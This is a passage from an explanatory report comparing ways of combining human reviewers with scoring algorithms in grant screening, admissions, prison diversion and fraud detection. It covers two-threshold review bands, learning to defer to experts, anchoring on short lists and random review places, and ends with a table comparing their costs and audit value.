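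The evaluators also worried that knowing a proposal was flagged would influence them. The foundation still tells them, because otherwise they could not limit themselves to looking for a reasonable doubt. It stresses that rescuing a poor proposal leads only to a needless peer review, while confirming a wrong flag may lose a good project.

A wrong flag now excludes the applicant from more than one round. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars researchers from leading a proposal in 2027 if they led one that failed this check in 2026. The foundation also excludes people whose proposals scored poorly in peer review, but at least three experts had read those proposals in detail. In 2024, applicants could not contest a rejection that the evaluators had confirmed. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, called this a major concern and recommended an appeal.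 *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) listed plans to explain the algorithm's results and give the public access to the algorithm.

The foundation's published figures make a basic audit possible. In 2025 and 2026 together, 11.5% of proposals led by women and 9.0% of those led by men did not reach peer review. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it doesn't establish discrimination, but the foundation should keep watching it. To find the cause, an auditor would need to know whether the models flagged women's proposals more often or the evaluators reversed fewer of those flags.

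This design takes too much staff time when the model would reject most cases. The foundation's models flag about a fifth of proposals, but if the hardship fund gave each of its 800 rejected applications one six-minute check, it would use 80 of its 100 hours, leaving time for only 40 full reviews.

### GRADE and quick checks at both ends

In the early 2010s, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin introduced GRADE, a system for doctoral admissions. A statistical model trained on past admissions decisions estimated how likely the committee was to admit each applicant. A person still looked at every application, but the committee spent most of its time on borderline applicants and checked the clearer cases quickly. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built GRADE, reported that it reduced full reviews by 71% and total reviewing time by at least 74%.

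GRADE saved so much time because most files received only a brief reading, but this is also its main risk. The model predicted what the committee would do, so a committee member checking its prediction would probably share any preference it had learned. For example, the words "best" and "award" in a reference letter counted in an applicant's favour, while "good" and "class" counted against them. An applicant whose referee wrote in a plainer style could be rated lower by both the model and the person checking it.

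By 2020 the department had stopped using GRADE. Critics said it could perpetuate existing inequalities in the field, but the department said it stopped because changes in its data and software had made the system increasingly difficult to maintain. That explanation does not settle whether GRADE had treated applicants unfairly.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A system with two cut-offs accepts cases above the upper one, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show how to place the cut-offs for a given number of reviews. If *p* is the model's estimate that a case needs action, and both kinds of error are equally bad, then

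*errors prevented by one review, on average = the smaller of p and 1 − p*

Reviewing a case scored at 50% prevents an error half the time, compared with one time in 50 for a case scored at 2%. The agency should therefore review the cases closest to 50%.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases in which most scores were near 0 or 1. They measured the results by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1. When people reviewed the best-chosen 20% of cases, F1 reached about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. For a real system that matches database records, Muric and Minton estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct answers for those records, so they calculated the estimate from the model's own probabilities, and it holds only if those probabilities match how often the model is correct.

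The method also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. For a real reviewer, the formula becomes

*gain from a review = reviewer's accuracy − the larger of p and 1 − p*

If a model's confidence estimates are reliable, replacing its decisions with those of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would improve accuracy where the model's confidence is 50% but reduce it where the confidence is 95%. This is a reason not to assign people the cases where confidence is high. Having people decide the uncertain cases would not improve accuracy if they are no more accurate on those cases than the model is.

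Missing a case that needs action is seldom exactly as bad as acting needlessly. In the worked example, about 2% of the last 600 cases need action, so two cut-offs placed around 50% would automatically reject all 600, including the 12 that need action. If missing a case were nine times as bad as acting needlessly, reviews would be most valuable for cases with a 10% chance of needing action, and the agency should move its review band down. Muric and Minton's method can weight the two errors differently, but they did not test this.

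The upper cut-off needs care too. If a high score leads to a fraud accusation, accepting that score automatically means accusing someone before any person has read the file. An agency can avoid this by automating only favourable results, as Canada does for some findings in its visitor visa system.

A British trial found too few clear cases to justify having software decide them. The UK allocates much of its university research funding through a national assessment, for which more than 1,000 experts scored 185,594 publications and other outputs in 2021. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, describes a test of whether software could score the journal articles it was most certain about, which proved practical for only a small percentage. The model used journal citation rates as an input, which created an incentive to chase higher rates. The researchers decided that the time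 saved did not outweigh this incentive and advised against using the model in the 2029 assessment. They tested older machine learning methods, so current language models might be able to score more of the articles.

### A simulation of prison-diversion admissions

Adult Redeploy Illinois offers some defendants treatment and supervision in the community instead of prison, but its places are limited. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* reports that Zhiqiang Zhang, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward studied how to fill them. They gave each person a priority score that weighs the savings from avoiding prison against the costs of the programme and of any new offence. Nobody knows a person's true risk, so the score averages over the possible risk levels, weighted by how likely each is.

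In their simulations, human review helped most when the model was least certain whether to admit someone. A person with a steady job, stable housing and a treatable addiction is an easy choice, because the risk is low and the likely benefit is high. Someone with a higher risk might benefit even more, and an officer could gather more information about such a case.

The simulated reviewers always made the right decision, so the result shows where review could help, but real officers would achieve less. Even when a perfect reviewer removes someone the model admitted by mistake, the free place goes to the next person in the ranking, whose admission may also be a mistake. The programme could reduce this risk by reviewing the replacement before offering the place.

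The selective labels problem also affects the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. A Chicago Booth video about the study explains that data exist only for people who were admitted. The model can therefore make wrong predictions with high confidence about the kinds of people the programme has usually turned away, and a system with two cut-offs would not send those cases to a reviewer.

### Matching cases to reviewers

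Agencies usually give a case to whoever is free, but reviewers differ in which kinds of case they judge well. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that assigns cases with these differences in mind. Most of the team work for Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. One model estimates whether a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A program then divides all the cases among the analysts and the first model to minimise the total cost of errors, without giving any analyst more work than they have time for.

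Assigning all the cases together can produce more correct decisions than giving each case in turn to whoever is best at it. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of being right about case 1 and an 80% chance of being right about case 2, while Ben's chances are 85% and 50%. Each has time for one case. If Ana takes case 1 because she is better at it than Ben, Ben is left with case 2, and together they can expect 1.4 correct decisions. If they swap cases, they can expect 1.65.

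Earlier methods for teams needed every analyst to judge every case in the training data. This one needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is closer to the records an agency would have. It also lets a manager change the workload limits each day, for instance when someone is ill. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

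The analysts in that test were computer-generated, and real ones may have less predictable strengths. To learn those strengths, an agency has to know which past decisions were right, which it often knows only for the cases it acted on. The likely gain for the hardship fund is small. Its reviewers read 14 qualifying cases without recognising them. If they missed 8.4% fewer, the fund would find about one more, and the 30 unread cases would stay unread.

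Matching also makes staff harder to compare, because the best reviewer may receive the hardest cases and so make the most mistakes. An auditor would need a record of why each case went to a particular person. The auditor should also check whether the system sends some groups' cases to the model more often than others'.

### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

In this design, a reviewer reads the file and records a provisional decision before seeing the score, then confirms or changes the decision. The experiments with legal testimony suggest that this order protects people from a wrong assessment.

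Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a funder that followed its normal process for a whole funding round, then showed AI-generated reports to the main decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. The funder says the reports matched many of its own assessments and influenced decisions on marginal proposals because they included points its reviewers had not flagged. Whether those decisions were better will depend partly on how the projects turn out.

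Recording reviewers' decisions both before and after they see the model's score gives an auditor much better evidence than an override rate. Suppose reviewers agree with the model in 80 of 100 cases before seeing its score and in 95 afterwards. Reviewers changed their decisions in at least 15 cases after seeing the score, and an auditor can check whether those changes were improvements. The affected person also benefits, because the file contains a reason the reviewer wrote before seeing the score.

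If writing up the first decision takes three minutes per case, 200 cases take ten extra hours, which staff could otherwise use for 20 reviews. Staff also lose any time they would have saved by using the score to guide their reading.

Asking reviewers to record a first decision before they see the score fails if they can guess the score. Staff who receive files in ranked order know the first one scored highest, so the agency should shuffle the files. Even then, they know every file came from the top 200. Rushed reviewers might also write a token first decision, then base their real one on the score.

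### A short list instead of a single recommendation

An algorithm can also offer several candidates and let a person choose. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, studied when this makes the best candidate more likely to be chosen. In their main model, the algorithm and the person each have an imperfect ranking of all the candidates. Rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. The algorithm shows its top few candidates, and the person picks the one they rank highest.

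If the two rankings are independent and equally accurate, showing the person exactly two candidates always gives a better chance of picking the best one than either the person or the algorithm has alone. The proof pairs each situation where the person corrects the algorithm's mistake with one where the person replaces a correct choice with a wrong one.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, from best to worst, and an algorithm shows a person its top two. If the algorithm ranks them C, A, B, it shows C and A. A person whose own ranking is A, B, C picks A, which rescues the decision from the algorithm's mistake. Swapping A and C in both rankings gives the matching failure. The algorithm now correctly puts A first, with the ranking A, C, B, but the person ranks them C, B, A and picks C. The two rankings contain two wrongly ordered pairs in the rescue and four in the failure, so the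 rescue is more likely. Donahue and colleagues prove that no rescue is less likely than its matching failure and that some are more likely, so the person helps overall.

Anchoring reverses this result. A completely anchored person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and departs from it only through random error. Swapping A and C now changes both rankings in the same way, so it doesn't change how likely the person is to depart from the algorithm. Only the algorithm's accuracy still matters, and because the algorithm is always more likely to put the best candidate first than lower down, every failure is more likely than the matching rescue. A completely anchored person therefore always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate they are and however many candidates they see.

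The table shows the results of these rules for three candidates and a short list of two. Each ranking gets the whole order right 49% of the time.

| Who chooses | Chance of picking the best candidate |
|---|---|
| The algorithm or the person alone | 67% |
| The algorithm lists two, and an independent person picks | 69% |
| The algorithm lists two, and a completely anchored person picks | 55% |

In this example, a person who judges independently gains less than three percentage points, while one who is completely anchored loses more than eleven. Real people are usually somewhere in between. In simulations with five candidates, Donahue and colleagues found that a partly anchored person could still help if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

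When the person is somewhat more accurate than the algorithm, the two can do better together than either would alone. When the algorithm is more accurate, this is possible only if the difference is very small. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Donahue (2023) notes that algorithms already outperform people in many places that use them, so a gain from combining the two will often be hard to achieve.

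An employer can reduce anchoring by listing candidates in random order without scores, but a recruiter who reads the same CVs as the model may still make the same mistakes. The mathematics covers only the chance of finding the best candidate. A recruiter who always picks the first name may satisfy an employer's rule that a person must choose, but adds nothing to the decision. The choice also doesn't help applicants who were left off the list.

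### Reserving some places for a random draw

The agency could review the top 180 cases and choose the other 20 at random from the remaining 820. If three of the cases ranked 181st to 200th need action, the agency would no longer be sure to review those three, and the random 20 would include about one case that needs action on average. If reviewers recognize the usual 80% of the cases that need action, they would find about 54 in total, compared with 56 if they reviewed the top 200.

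In exchange for those two cases, the agency learns something about its unread files in every round without adding staff. The random reviews also give the developer outcomes for low-scoring cases, though a single round provides little evidence.

The random draw helps individuals less, because someone ranked below 180th has only about a 2.4% chance of being drawn. It is no substitute for a right to a review. The design fails as an audit if staff replace inconvenient cases, or if they read the random files less carefully because they expect to find nothing.

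The agency could also hold a draw near the cut-off, filling the last 20 places at random from the people ranked 181st to 220th so that each has an even chance. This would be fairer where they are only a point or two apart and the score is not that precise, but the agency would learn nothing about the cases further down.

Choosing proposals for review by lottery is less drastic than awarding grants by lottery. Evaluators at the "la Caixa" Foundation suggested a lottery among all the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation declined because about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature. It also ruled out a lottery after peer review because interviews often change the order. In 2020, proposals moved an average of almost four places out of twelve between peer review and interview.

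### Comparing the designs

Several of these designs can be combined. The hardship fund could shuffle 180 top-ranked files with 20 random ones and hide the scores until reviewers had recorded a decision. Reviewers would then be less likely to skim the random files, because they could not tell which ones were random. The table compares the designs separately, with costs taken from the worked example where possible.

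| Design | Review quality | Audit | Contestation | Cost in reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check proposed rejections | Can rescue wrongly rejected cases, but quick readings miss unusual ones | Records a human decision on every rejection | Someone has read the file and can give a reason, but an appeal is still needed | 80 hours for 800 six-minute checks |
| Two cut-offs | Puts time into doubtful cases | Leaves confident mistakes unseen without random checks | People whom the system rejects automatically need a way to reach a reviewer | Depends on how many cases fall between the cut-offs |
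| Matching cases to reviewers | Small gain in simulations | Makes reviewers' error rates harder to compare | Little change | No extra reviewing time |
| Judging before seeing the score | Protects against wrong scores if reviewers cannot guess them | Shows which decisions the score changed | Preserves a reason written without the score | About 10 extra hours for 200 cases |
| Short list of candidates | Helps if the person judges independently, harms if they are completely anchored | Shows which candidates the person passed over | Nothing for those left off the list | Low, because the person compares only a few candidates |
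| Random places | Finds about two fewer cases | Allows an estimate of how many cases the ranking misses | A small chance of review, but no right to one | None extra, because 20 of the 200 places move |
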